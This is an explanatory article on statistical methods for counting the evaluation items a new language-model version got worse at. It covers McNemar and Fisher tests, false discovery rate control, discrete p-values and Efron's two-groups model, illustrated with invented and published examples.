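# Estimating how many evaluation items a new model version got worse at: two-groups models and correlated items

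## The problem: counting the items a new version got worse at

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. The companies that build these models release new versions every few months. To compare a new version with the old one, they run an evaluation, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and usually report only each version's average score. That average can rise even when the new version gets worse at some of the questions. Estimating how many is difficult because answers vary from run to run and many losses are too small to attribute to a particular question. Most of the statistical tools for this come from gene-expression studies, in which biologists compare the activity of thousands of genes between two groups of patients to estimate how many genes differ.

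### Items, trials and pass probabilities

An *item* is one question or task in an evaluation, and a *trial* is one independent attempt at it by a model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws the same distinction but calls an item a "task". A model's success rate varies by item, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, and a model may pass an item on one trial and fail it on the next.

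An item's *pass probability* is the chance that a given version answers it correctly on one trial. Evaluators can't observe this probability directly, so they have to infer it from the number of correct answers in K trials. A *regressed item* is one whose pass probability is lower under the new version than under the old one, regardless of the observed scores.

The change in the average score is the sum of all the changes in pass probability divided by the number of items, so gains offset losses. In an invented evaluation of 1,000 items, 100 items rise by 0.6 in pass probability under the new version, 80 fall by 0.5, and 820 stay the same. The gains add up to 60 and the losses to 40, so the average rises by 20/1,000, or 2 percentage points. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) uses the same counts of 100 gains and 80 losses to illustrate what a 2-point gain may conceal. The same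 gain could also come from 40 items rising by 0.5 with none falling, or from all 1,000 items rising by 0.02. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) lists these three patterns (a small uniform gain, a large gain on a few items, and a mixture of gains and losses) and points out that the average can be the same for all three. The number of regressed items is 80 in the mixture and zero in the other two.

Developers, customers and safety evaluators all need that number. Developers deciding on a release use what Anthropic calls regression evals, sets of tasks that the old version passed nearly every time, to catch anything the new version has lost. Customers often have to upgrade because, as Xu and Wu describe, vendors retire old models on published schedules, and software that depends on them must move to a successor or stop working. If that software relied on the old model's behaviour on particular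 inputs, it may fail on them even if the new model is better on average. A safety evaluator would want to know if a new version that refuses more dangerous requests overall now complies with 80 that the old version refused.

### Why one flip is weak evidence

The obvious way to count regressed items, running each version once and counting the items that went from correct to incorrect, also counts items that did not change. An unchanged item with pass probability p flips from correct to incorrect with probability p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5. An item whose pass probability fell from 0.9 to 0.4 flips with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, only about twice as often, so the count misses it 46% of the time. If unchanged items with p = 0.5 outnumber such regressed items by ten to one, fewer than one flip in five comes from a regressed item.

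Xu and Wu gave 900 public test items to three successive OpenAI models, with 50 trials per item per model. They then drew one trial at random for each item and model to see what a one-shot comparison would have found. Across the three possible upgrades between those models, the single trials produced 175 correct-to-incorrect flips. The full 50 trials confirmed 87 of these as reliable regressions, meaning a statistically significant fall of at least 20 percentage points. Another 54 were inconclusive, 26 were on items that had changed by less than 20 points either way, and 8 were on items that had reliably improved. Of the 202 reliable regressions, 115 showed no correct-to-incorrect flip in the single trials.

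Cacioli ran a similar comparison on two versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, with ten trials per item. A single run flagged 329 items as better or worse, but 83 of those (25%) had not reliably changed by the ten-trial standard. (The paper's abstract describes this as a quarter of the unchanged items, which is a different quantity.) The single run also missed 179 of the 425 items that had reliably changed. Some of this disagreement may come from the decoding method rather than noise, because the model always picked its most probable next word in the single run (greedy decoding) but sampled words at random in the ten trials.

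Questions can change score between runs of the same model even with the randomness turned off. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same Llama model twice with the same command on 25,282 questions. The average moved by 0.02 points, but 1.3% of the questions, about 330, changed score. Moving the model to different hardware raised the share to 2.7%. The cause is rounding error in the model's arithmetic, which depends on the machine and even on which other requests the machine is handling at the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise treats this noise as something that fixing the random seed or lowering the randomness setting can reduce but not eliminate.

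### Testing many items at once

More trials help, and a hypothesis test is the standard way to judge the results. The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the item's pass probability is the same under both versions. Suppose the old version got 9 of 10 trials right and the new version got 4 of 10. If the null hypothesis is true, every way of dividing the 13 correct and 7 incorrect answers between the two versions, ten to each, is equally likely. The new version gets 4 or fewer correct answers in 2.9% of these divisions. This 2.9% is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, many researchers call a p-value below 0.05 significant.

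The chance that an item with a p-value of 0.029 is unchanged depends partly on how common unchanged items are, so it is not simply 2.9%. In a large evaluation, unchanged items may be very common. If each of the 80 losses among the earlier 1,000 items is a fall from 0.9 to 0.4, the shuffling test with ten trials per version and a 0.05 threshold catches about 53 of them on average. It also flags up to 5% of the 820 unchanged items, or 41. At worst, then, 41 of the 94 flagged items are false alarms. The *multiple-testing problem* is that an error rate tolerable for one test produces many errors over a thousand tests.

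The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but makes real drops much harder to detect. For 1,000 items the threshold becomes 0.00005, and with ten trials per version, only a drop from 10 out of 10 to 0 out of 10 meets it.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that in many studies a few false alarms do no harm so long as they make up a small part of the list. They defined the *false discovery rate* (FDR) as the expected share of false alarms among the reported cases, counting the share as zero when there is nothing to report. Their procedure for keeping it below a chosen level q has four steps:

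1. Choose q, for example 5%.
2. Compute a p-value for each of the m items and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give the item at rank i the threshold i × q / m.
4. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold. Report that item and every item with a smaller p-value.

Here is an invented case with ten items and q = 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | Reported? |
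|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.060 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.220 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.450 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.680 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.930 | 0.050 | no | no |

Rank four is the largest that passes, so the procedure reports four items, including the third, which missed its own threshold. Bonferroni would report one item, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would report five. The thresholds rise with rank because a longer list can include more false alarms at the same 5% rate. If all ten items were unchanged, a cutoff of 0.019 would let through 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 of them on average, which is just under 5% of the four reported.

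Benjamini and Hochberg proved that the procedure controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent. Bradley Efron's textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* calls independence among the null cases "usually an unrealistic assumption", but notes that the proof also holds under some forms of positive dependence. The procedure can identify many more cases than stricter methods. In the chapter's running example, a prostate cancer study of 6,033 genes, it identifies 28 genes at q = 10%, while a refinement of the Bonferroni correction identifies 9.

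### Did the average fall, which items fell, and how many?

Reports on model upgrades often conflate three questions. One is whether the average fell, which Kübler and colleagues address with a version of McNemar's 1947 test. It uses only the items on which the two versions disagree. If the versions are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so a large surplus of losses is evidence of a decline. The test is sensitive enough that a drop of 0.29 points on about 20,000 questions gave a p-value of 0.025. But 80 losses and 100 gains give a p-value of about 0.94, which is correctly no evidence of a fall, since the average rose.

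The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tries to identify which items got worse, but it may find very few of them. In the invented evaluation, with ten trials per version and q = 5%, it would usually flag no more than a handful of the 80 regressed items, and often none. The pass probability of each regressed item really fell by 0.5, but ten trials seldom produce a p-value small enough to be flagged when a thousand items are tested.

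The number of regressed items can still be estimated well. Suppose that 94 of the evaluation's 1,000 items have p-values below 0.05. If no item had changed, chance alone would put at most about 50 there on average. The surplus of 44 points to at least that many regressed items, even though any particular item among the 94 could well be a false alarm. The true number is 80, and the subtraction gives a lower figure mostly because it misses regressed items with p-values above 0.05. Still, an estimate of "at least 44" is far more informative about the upgrade than a list of two items. The main weakness of the estimate is that the 50 is an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the comparison. When items tend to go wrong together, the number of false alarms in one actual comparison can be far above or below 50, and the surplus rises or falls with it.

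Kübler and colleagues are sceptical of counting changed items. They argue that flips occur even when nobody has altered the model, so there is no principled null hypothesis about the number of flips. That seems correct for single runs. With repeated trials, however, each item has a definite null hypothesis, "the pass probability is the same under both versions", and one can work out what results to expect from a set of unchanged items.

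Geneticists have long treated the count as a result in its own right. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, developed FDR methods for experiments that test thousands of genes at once. Ritchie, Phipson and colleagues (2015), in *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies*, describe a widely used software package with a function that estimates how many truly changed genes "remain to be identified". The estimated count can be much larger than the number of genes identified, as in a breast cancer study that compared tumours from 7 patients with a mutation in the gene BRCA1 and 8 with a mutation in BRCA2. *‘SGoFicance Trace’* estimates that about 895 of 3,170 genes truly differed between the two groups, while Storey and Tibshirani could identify only 160 at an FDR of 5%. Their own estimate of the total was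 more than 1,000, since they put the share of genes that did not differ at 67%, according to *Determination of the differentially expressed genes in microarray experiments using local FDR*. *Kerfdr* uses a slightly larger set of genes from the same study and estimates that 33.6% differed, but only 69 genes had an estimated chance below 5% of not differing.

These estimates agree fairly well, but different methods don't always agree. *A constrained polynomial regression procedure for estimating the local False Discovery Rate* ran five methods on the same data. Four put the unchanged share at 66% or 67%. The fifth, a program called locfdr, put it at 100%, which would mean that no gene differed. The paper attributes the 100% estimate to the unchanged share in these data being below 90%.

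## Turning repeated answers into one test statistic per item

To estimate how many items regressed, an evaluator first needs one number per item that measures how far its score moved relative to the noise. This is usually a *z-value*, the difference between the two model versions' scores divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone.

### Calculating the z-value

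Suppose the old version answers an item correctly in x_old of K trials, and the new version in x_new of K. Under the null hypothesis both versions have the same pass probability, so the pooled two-proportion formula estimates it from all the trials together, as p̄ = (x_old + x_new) / 2K. Then

z = (x_new/K − x_old/K) / √(p̄(1 − p̄) × 2/K)

An item that goes from 40 of 50 correct to 28 of 50 has a difference of 0.56 − 0.80 = −0.24. The pooled rate is 68/100 = 0.68, so the standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 × 0.04) = 0.0933 and z = −0.24/0.0933 = −2.57. The minus sign means the new version did worse. When K is large, the z-values of unchanged items approximately follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 1 in 200 unchanged items will have a z-value of −2.57 or lower.

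Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, does much the same for 3,748 California high schools, comparing the shares of advantaged and disadvantaged students who passed a mathematics test. His formula subtracts the typical gap between the two groups and estimates each group's noise from its own pass rate instead of a pooled one. Using separate rates barely changes the z-value of the item above, to −2.66. But the choice matters a lot for an item that goes from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5. Each version's five answers are identical, so the unpooled standard error is zero and the z-value is infinite, while the pooled formula gives −3.16.

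Cacioli makes a more serious departure by dividing every item's difference by one shared standard error. For the two Llama versions it is 0.085, so any change of at least 0.167 counts as reliable. A drop from 5 of 10 to 3 of 10 meets that threshold, yet an unchanged item with a pass probability of 0.4 would show a gap at least that large about half the time. The shared standard error is too small for such items because it averages over the whole benchmark, including the many items on which the models' results never vary. Cacioli considers it conservative because letting it vary with difficulty classified even more changes as reliable, but it clearly isn't conservative for items of middling difficulty.

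### Fisher's exact test

The normal approximation is poor when K is small. *Fisher's exact test* avoids it. The shuffling test in the earlier example of 9 and 4 correct answers out of 10 was its one-sided form, which considers only falls. If the two versions together gave s correct answers, the probability that exactly x of them belong to the new version is

C(K, x) × C(K, s − x) / C(2K, s)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Adding this up for the observed x and everything below it gives the one-sided p-value. Doubling that gives the two-sided p-value, which allows for changes in either direction.

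For the fall from 40 to 28, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.018, while the normal approximation gives 0.010. For the fall from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5, the exact p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, which is five times the approximate value of 0.0016.

An exact p-value can also be converted back into a z-value by finding the point on the standard normal curve with the same probability below it, as Efron does with a different test for genes. The fall from 40 to 28 has a one-sided p-value of 0.0088, which corresponds to z = −2.37.

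### How many trials it takes to name an item

The number of trials limits how small a p-value can get. The smallest comes from a complete reversal, in which one version is right every time and the other is wrong every time. The table shows how many complete reversals there must be before the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags any items, for 2,000 items and an FDR of 5%.

| Trials per version (K) | Ways to divide the answers | Two-sided p-value of a complete reversal | Complete reversals needed |
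|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | no number is enough |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 | 318 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000011 | 1 |
| 50 | about 10²⁹ | about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1 |

The 318 comes from the procedure's threshold at rank i, i × 0.05/2,000, which first reaches 0.0079 at i = 318. With K = 5, the procedure can otherwise report items only if 1,905 of them have p-values of 0.048, the next-smallest possible value, or less. An evaluator who cares only about falls can use one-sided p-values, which halves the requirement to 159. Five trials per item is realistic, since Xu and Wu describe an evaluation by Toloka that ran 711 business workflows five times each. With Fisher's test, it would take 113 complete reversals to report any of those workflows at a 5% FDR.

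One trial per version cannot identify which individual items changed. When Xu and Wu applied their test to single trials drawn from their data, it recovered none of the 457 reliable changes they had found with 50 trials.

If an item goes from all correct to all wrong, the procedure can report it on its own only with at least ten trials. With ten trials, smaller falls are reported only if other items also have small p-values. A fall from 9 of 10 to 1 of 10 has a p-value of 0.0011, so at least 44 items must have p-values that small. With 50 trials, an item that starts at 40 correct must drop to 18 or fewer to be reported on its own. The fall from 40 to 28 would be reported only if at least 706 other items had p-values at least as small.

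For a fixed change in pass probability, the typical z-value grows in size with the square root of K, the number of trials per item for each version. When the pass probability falls from 0.80 to 0.56, the typical z-value is about −1.15 with 10 trials, −2.57 with 50 and −5.14 with 200. Doubling the z-value therefore requires four times as many trials. Running 50 trials on each of 2,000 items requires 200,000 answers across the two versions.

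Estimating how many items got worse takes far fewer trials per item than identifying which ones did. Suppose every one of the 2,000 items falls from 0.9 to 0.4 in pass probability, and K = 5. Only about 92 items will pass all five trials with the old version and fail all five with the new one, so Benjamini-Hochberg will almost certainly report nothing. But about 449 items will have p-values below 0.05, compared with at most about 95 on average if no items had changed, which is enough to show that hundreds of items changed.

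### Floor items, ceiling items and p-values of exactly 1

A *floor item* is one that both versions fail on every trial, and a *ceiling item* is one that both pass on every trial. For either kind, the pooled formula divides zero by zero. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1, because there is only one way to split the passes and failures between the two versions.

These items can make up most of an evaluation. Cacioli used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and set aside 52% of them for the Llama pair and 67% for a pair of Alibaba's Qwen models. The share depends on how hard the test is for the models. Xu and Wu screened 30 questions from each of several benchmarks on stronger models. Only 2 of the 30 MMLU-Pro questions had a success rate between 10% and 90% for any model, compared with 21 of 30 olympiad mathematics problems.

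An item can pass every trial even if its pass probability is below 1. An item with a pass probability of 0.74 passes all 10 of its trials about one time in twenty. With 50 trials, an item with a pass probability of 0.94 gets a perfect score about as often. Some items that appear to be at ceiling may therefore have regressed slightly.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, to save money. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions with some randomness, and 5,604 questions never changed score. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the flips caused by one compressed version of the model and 89% of those caused by another. This works well for detecting a fall in the average. It is riskier for counting regressed items, because the new version has the most room to fall on questions the old version always passes. Items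 are safer to drop if neither version has shown any variation on them, and even then the evaluator should keep them in the total.

Items between floor and ceiling also produce few distinct p-values. With K = 5, the 36 possible pairs of scores give only seven two-sided p-values: 0.008, 0.048, 0.167, 0.206, 0.444, 0.524 and 1. An unchanged item gets a p-value of exactly 1 about 66% of the time if its pass probability is 0.5, and 90% of the time if its pass probability is 0.9.

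This pile-up distorts the count. Many methods assume that the p-values of unchanged items spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that half of them lie above 0.5. Doubling the share of all p-values above 0.5 should then roughly estimate the share of unchanged items. But with K = 5 and a pass probability of 0.5, about 85% of unchanged items have p-values above 0.5, so if no items changed, the estimate would be about 170%. Meah and Döhler (2023), in *Improved null proportion estimators for multiple discrete tests with plug-in FDR control*, found the same problem in simulations of 500 tests based on small counts. Every null hypothesis was true, so the correct share was 1, but the median estimate was 1.6. Overestimating the unchanged share leads an evaluator to undercount the items that regressed or miss them altogether.

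### Remedies for coarse counts

The most direct remedy is to calculate the p-values that unchanged items would produce. *Voxelwise statistical methods to localize practice variation in brain tumor surgery* does this for thousands of locations in the brain, comparing how often two surgical practices left tumour behind at each one. It lists every p-value that Fisher's test could give at each location, with its probability, and adds up these probabilities over all locations. The same calculation works for evaluation items. For 2,000 unchanged items with K = 5 and pass probabilities of 0.5, it would predict about 43 p-values below 0.05, less than half the 100 expected if p-values were evenly spread. Meah and Döhler use the same information to rescale the estimate of the unchanged share. They prove that the rescaled estimate is never larger than the original and that Benjamini-Hochberg still controls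 the FDR when it uses the rescaled one, provided the tests are independent.

Another option is the *mid-p-value*, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Habiger and Rudra (2026), in *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values*, give an example with five trials that tests whether a success rate is 0.5 or higher. The probability of five successes is 0.031, and that of exactly four is 0.156. For four successes, the ordinary p-value is the sum, 0.188, and the mid-p-value is 0.031 + 0.078 = 0.109.

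Mid-p-values convert particularly well to z-values. A ceiling item has a one-sided p-value of 1, which converts to a z-value of plus infinity, but its mid-p-value is 0.5, which converts to zero. Any other item on which the two versions tie also has a mid-p-value of 0.5 and a z-value of zero. For the fall from 40 to 28, the mid-p-value gives z = −2.53, close to the −2.57 from the pooled formula.

*False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011) recommends mid-p-values for Benjamini-Hochberg because they are smaller than ordinary p-values and so yield at least as many reported cases. With mid-p-values, the proven limit on the FDR can exceed the chosen level q, though it may be much closer to q than to 2q.

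*Randomised p-values* replace the half with a random fraction between 0 and 1. In the five-trial example, four successes would give a p-value between 0.031 and 0.188. The p-values of unchanged items then spread perfectly evenly, so the usual estimates of the unchanged share apply. *Improved q-values for discrete uniform and homogeneous tests* (2020) notes this, but also notes a lack of known theoretical results on how well they perform. Randomising is hard to defend for a single item, because rerunning the analysis on the same answers gives a different p-value. Habiger (2014), in *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions*, prefers to report the range of possible p-values, without a random draw. The objection is weaker for a count over thousands of items, since most of the added noise averages out.

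Habiger and Rudra reduce the randomness by using the order of the trials to break ties. For instance, four successes followed by a failure might rank ahead of four successes with a failure among them. The ranking is arbitrary, but if the analyst fixes it in advance, the test keeps the same error rate and power in their example and depends much less on chance.

An evaluator can also skip p-values and model the counts. A *beta-binomial* model, which Cacioli suggests but does not fit, assumes that pass probabilities follow a flexible curve across items and that each item's score is a binomial count given its pass probability. This handles floor and ceiling items and accounts for scores being noisier in the middle of the range, but the estimate depends on the assumed curve being roughly right.

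If the model's internal probabilities are available, the evaluator can record the probability of the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten small models that differed only in their random starting point and measured how much their scores varied. On HumanEval, a programming test, the ratio of the average score to this variation rose from 7 to 124 when they used probabilities. These were scores for whole benchmarks, so the gain for individual items could be quite different. The probability of the right answer can also change without a change in how often the model passes the item.

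### One trial per version: McNemar's test

Many evaluations run each version only once. McNemar's test, which looks only at the items that flip, then gives one z-value for the whole evaluation. With b losses (correct to incorrect) and c gains (incorrect to correct), it is

z = (c − b) / √(b + c)

The exact version of the test treats the losses as heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, using 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test gave false alarms only 2.0% of the time on average. A mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, so they recommend it over the exact test. With thousands of flips, the choice makes little difference.

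Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use the exact one-sided test to check whether making a model cheaper to run has made it worse. They mainly examined quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with less precision. Comparing the versions question by question matters a great deal because treating the two average scores as independent makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large at typical values (50% accuracy and 10% flips), so real declines are mistaken for noise.

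They tested 13 compressed variants of four models on up to six benchmarks. They also tested four changes that should make no difference, including the rerun and the hardware switch described earlier. For each comparison they calculated three p-values, one from all the questions pooled, one from the largest drop on any benchmark, and one from combining the benchmarks' separate p-values. If a value below 0.05 on any of the three counts as a detection, the method flagged 8 of the 13 compressed variants and none of the four harmless changes. Using three tests raises the risk of a false alarm, in theory to as much as 15%, though in their simulations it stayed well below that.

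The benchmark-level tests can detect declines that pooling hides. One 8-bit variant of Llama had 577 losses and 549 gains overall, giving a pooled p-value of 0.21. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it had 17 losses and 4 gains, and both other tests detected a decline. Another detection was probably caused by a software fault. The accuracy of a 4-bit version of a larger Llama model fell from 57% to 18%, but a spot check with different software showed a much smaller drop.

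Kübler and colleagues warn against treating ten runs of one question as ten separate questions. If every run gave identical answers, the extra runs would add no information but would still shrink the p-value. They instead average each version's runs on each question, then randomly swap the two versions' averages to see how large a difference chance would produce.

### Why a net loss is not a count

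Two of the compressed Llama variants had nearly the same number of flips. One had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains (p = 0.000017), and the other had 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains (p = 0.60). McNemar's test rightly detects a decline in the first and none in the second, but the second may still have regressed on hundreds of questions and improved on hundreds of others. If the first variant's net loss of 199 is accurate, at least 199 questions regressed, because a question's pass probability can fall by at most 1. The true number could be far higher, and when there is no net loss, this minimum is zero.

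With only one trial per version, more sophisticated analysis of the same data could not distinguish regressions from chance variation. Suppose that 400 of an evaluation's 1,000 items have a pass probability of 0.5 under both versions, and the other 600 always give the same result. A single run of each version will produce about 100 losses and 100 gains, although no item has regressed. In a second evaluation of 1,000 items, 100 go from certain success to certain failure, 100 do the reverse, and the other 800 always give the same result. This evaluation also produces 100 losses and 100 gains, but 100 of its items have regressed.

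Running each item a second time on both model versions helps distinguish the two evaluations. In the first evaluation, only about 25 of the 400 variable items go from two correct answers to two incorrect ones by chance, while all 100 regressed items in the second evaluation do.

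## The two-groups model: from a histogram of differences to a count

If nothing changed between the versions, a histogram of the items' z-values should follow the standard normal curve. Regressed items add z-values on the left, and improved items add them on the right. The *two-groups model* uses the excess over this curve to estimate how many items changed. It also gives each item a probability of being unchanged.

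### The model and its two error rates

The model divides the items into two groups, unchanged and changed. The share of unchanged items is the *null proportion*, π0. Their z-values have density f0(z), and those of changed items have density f1(z), where a density is a curve whose area between two points gives the share of z-values expected there. All the items together have the density

f(z) = π0 f0(z) + (1 − π0) f1(z)

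The *local false discovery rate* is the probability that an item with z-value z is unchanged. By Bayes' rule, it is the unchanged items' part of the curve at z divided by the whole curve:

fdr(z) = π0 f0(z) / f(z)

The *tail false discovery rate* is the same probability for an item whose z-value is z or lower:

Fdr(z) = π0 F0(z) / F(z)

Here F0(z) and F(z) are the areas to the left of z under f0 and f. Efron points out that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure amounts to estimating Fdr, usually with π0 set to 1, and reporting every case up to the most lenient cutoff at which the estimate is at or below q.

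An invented evaluation has 6,000 items, of which 5,400 are unchanged, 360 regressed and 240 improved. The z-values of the unchanged items follow the standard normal distribution. Those of the regressed items follow a normal distribution with mean −2.5, and those of the improved items follow one with mean +2.5, both with standard deviation 1. With 50 trials per version, a fall in pass probability from 0.80 to 0.56 produces a z-value of roughly −2.5.

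At z = −3, the unchanged items contribute 0.9 × 0.0044 = 0.0040 to the density and the regressed items contribute 0.06 × 0.352 = 0.0211. The improved items contribute almost nothing, so the local rate is 0.0040/0.0251, or about 0.16. The table gives both rates at several z-values, with the number of items expected at or below each one.

| z | fdr(z) | Fdr(z) | Items at or below z | Regressed items among them |
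|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 24 | 24 |
| −3 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 118 | 111 |
| −2.89 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 136 | 126 |
| −2 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 372 | 249 |
| −1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 1,193 | 336 |
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.88 | 3,059 | 358 |

The tail rate is lower because it averages the local rate over all the items at or below z, including the most extreme ones. People who read the tail rate as the chance that a particular item is a false alarm will be too confident. In *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025) simulated 3,000 tests, 150 of which had real effects. Tests that just made the list at an FDR of 25% had about a 50% chance of being null.

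Efron reports cases with a local rate of 0.2 or less, a cutoff he admits is subjective. Xiang and colleagues' analysis implies that 0.2 is the best cutoff for someone who considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss. In the invented evaluation, this cutoff falls near z = −2.89 and catches about 126 of the 360 regressed items, along with about 10 false alarms.

The local rate also accounts for losses being more common than gains here. It is 0.20 at z = −2.89 but 0.27 at z = +2.89, although the two-sided p-values are identical. Cai's *Comment* (2008), a reply to Efron, argues for ranking cases by local rate for this reason. At the same rate of false alarms, ranking by p-value misses more real effects when the effects in the two directions differ in number or size. Cai's rule adds cases in order of local rate until the list's average local rate reaches the target. With a 10% target and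 only losses considered, the list would extend to about z = −2.75 and hold 161 items, 16 of them false alarms. The last item on it would have a 26% chance of being unchanged.

Xiang and colleagues show that the local rate makes sense for an evaluation's fixed set of items, each of which either regressed or did not, even though Bayes' rule seems to require that chance decided which items changed. They define the rate as the expected number of null cases at z divided by the expected number of all cases at z. The probability then comes from not knowing which item produced that z-value. A version of the definition also works for scores with few possible values, such as those from five trials.

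An evaluator who has prior information about a particular item should use it. In Efron's example, a gene has a local rate of 0.40 in a study where 90% of genes are null. If the investigators had good reason beforehand to give that gene only a 50% chance of being null, its local rate drops to 0.069. Similarly, if developers deliberately retrained the model on a topic, items on that topic should have a different starting probability from the rest.

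### Estimating the curve and the unchanged share

In a real evaluation, f and π0 are unknown. Efron's main example of how to estimate f is the prostate cancer study mentioned earlier, which measured 6,033 genes in 50 healthy men and 52 patients. His method has four steps:

1. Divide the z-axis into 49 bins of width 0.2 and count the genes in each.
2. Treat each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events. Its mean is 6,033 × 0.2 × f(x), where x is the middle of the bin.
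3. Assume that the logarithm of this mean is a seventh-degree polynomial in x, and find the coefficients that make the observed counts most probable.
4. Divide the fitted means by 6,033 × 0.2 to get the estimate of f.

A second-degree polynomial would force f to be a normal curve. The higher powers let it follow the extra z-values in the tails.

The bin from 3.1 to 3.3, which holds 17 genes, shows the effect of fitting a curve. With π0 = 0.93, which Efron estimated from the centre of the histogram, null genes should contribute 0.93 × 6,033 × 0.2 × 0.00238 = 2.68 of them, so the raw local rate is 2.68/17 = 0.16. The fitted curve gives 0.24 because it also uses the counts in neighbouring bins, and 17 is somewhat high compared with them. The method is quite accurate when the null distribution is known. In Efron's simulations with 1,500 independent cases, the estimate at z = 3 was typically within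 about 0.01 of the true rate of 0.12.

A common way to estimate π0, due to John Storey, uses the large p-values. Storey and Tibshirani write it as

π̂0 = (number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ))

where m is the number of tests and λ is a cutoff between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, this is the earlier rule of doubling the share of p-values above 0.5. In general, a share 1 − λ of the unchanged items should have p-values above λ, and few changed items do, so dividing by 1 − λ scales the number up to all the unchanged items.

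In the 6,000-item evaluation, about 2,720 two-sided p-values exceed 0.5, from 2,700 unchanged items and 20 changed ones. The estimate of π0 is 2,720/3,000 = 0.907, which implies 560 changed items when the true number is 600. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 excludes more of the changed items and brings the expected estimate to 573. But the estimate then uses only about 543 p-values, so its standard deviation rises from about 74 items to about 221, even if the items are independent.

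Storey and Tibshirani compute the estimate of π0 for values of λ from 0 to 0.95, fit a smooth curve through the results and use its value at λ = 1, which avoids picking a single λ. On the breast cancer data this gave the same 67% as λ = 0.5. They describe the remaining 33% as a lower bound on the share of genes that differed, because changed genes with large p-values can only raise the estimate. With few trials per item, the formula needs the corrections for coarse counts described earlier.

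### Adding up the probabilities

An item with z-value z has probability 1 − fdr(z) of having changed. The sum of these probabilities over all the items estimates how many changed. Since fdr(z) × f(z) = π0 f0(z), the expected sum for N items is

N ∫ [1 − fdr(z)] f(z) dz = N ∫ [f(z) − π0 f0(z)] dz = N(1 − π0)

Efron (2007), in *Size, power and false discovery rates*, uses this identity to estimate where on the z-axis the changed genes lie. To count regressed items, the evaluator adds up 1 − fdr(z) over the items with negative z-values only. If f0 is symmetric around zero, half the unchanged items should have negative z-values, so

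estimated number of regressed items ≈ (number of negative z-values) − N π0 / 2

In the invented evaluation, this is 3,059 − 2,700 = 359, compared with the true 360. The sum leaves out about two regressed items that got positive z-values by chance, and includes one or two improved items that got negative ones.

The count is sensitive to errors in π0 because the subtraction leaves a small difference between two large numbers. An error of one percentage point in π0 moves the count by 30 items, and using Storey's 0.907 instead of the true 0.9 lowers it from 359 to 339. Chance adds more error. If the items are independent, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 52 items. To reflect this uncertainty, a report on this upgrade would give a range of roughly 240 to 440 regressed items rather than the single figure 339.

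Most of the 359 come from items that an evaluator could not report individually:

| Range of z | Items | Expected number changed | Average chance that an item changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −2.89 | 136 | 126 | 92% |
| −2.89 to −2 | 236 | 123 | 52% |
| −2 to −1 | 821 | 87 | 11% |
| −1 to 0 | 1,867 | 23 | 1% |

The items between −2.89 and −2 contain almost as many regressions as the reportable ones, but reporting all 236 would include about 112 false alarms. About 87 of the 821 items in the next range are regressions, but their z-values don't distinguish them from the other items.

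The gap is much wider in the prostate data. With π0 = 0.93, about 422 of the 6,033 genes should differ between patients and healthy men, but only 51 have a local rate of 0.2 or less, 25 on the negative side and 26 on the positive. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 10% reports 60 genes, including the 28 on the positive side mentioned earlier. Efron estimates that the average local rate among the genes that differ is 0.68, so a typical one looks more like a null gene. He expects a repeat of the whole study to produce a different list of about 50 genes that barely overlaps with the first.

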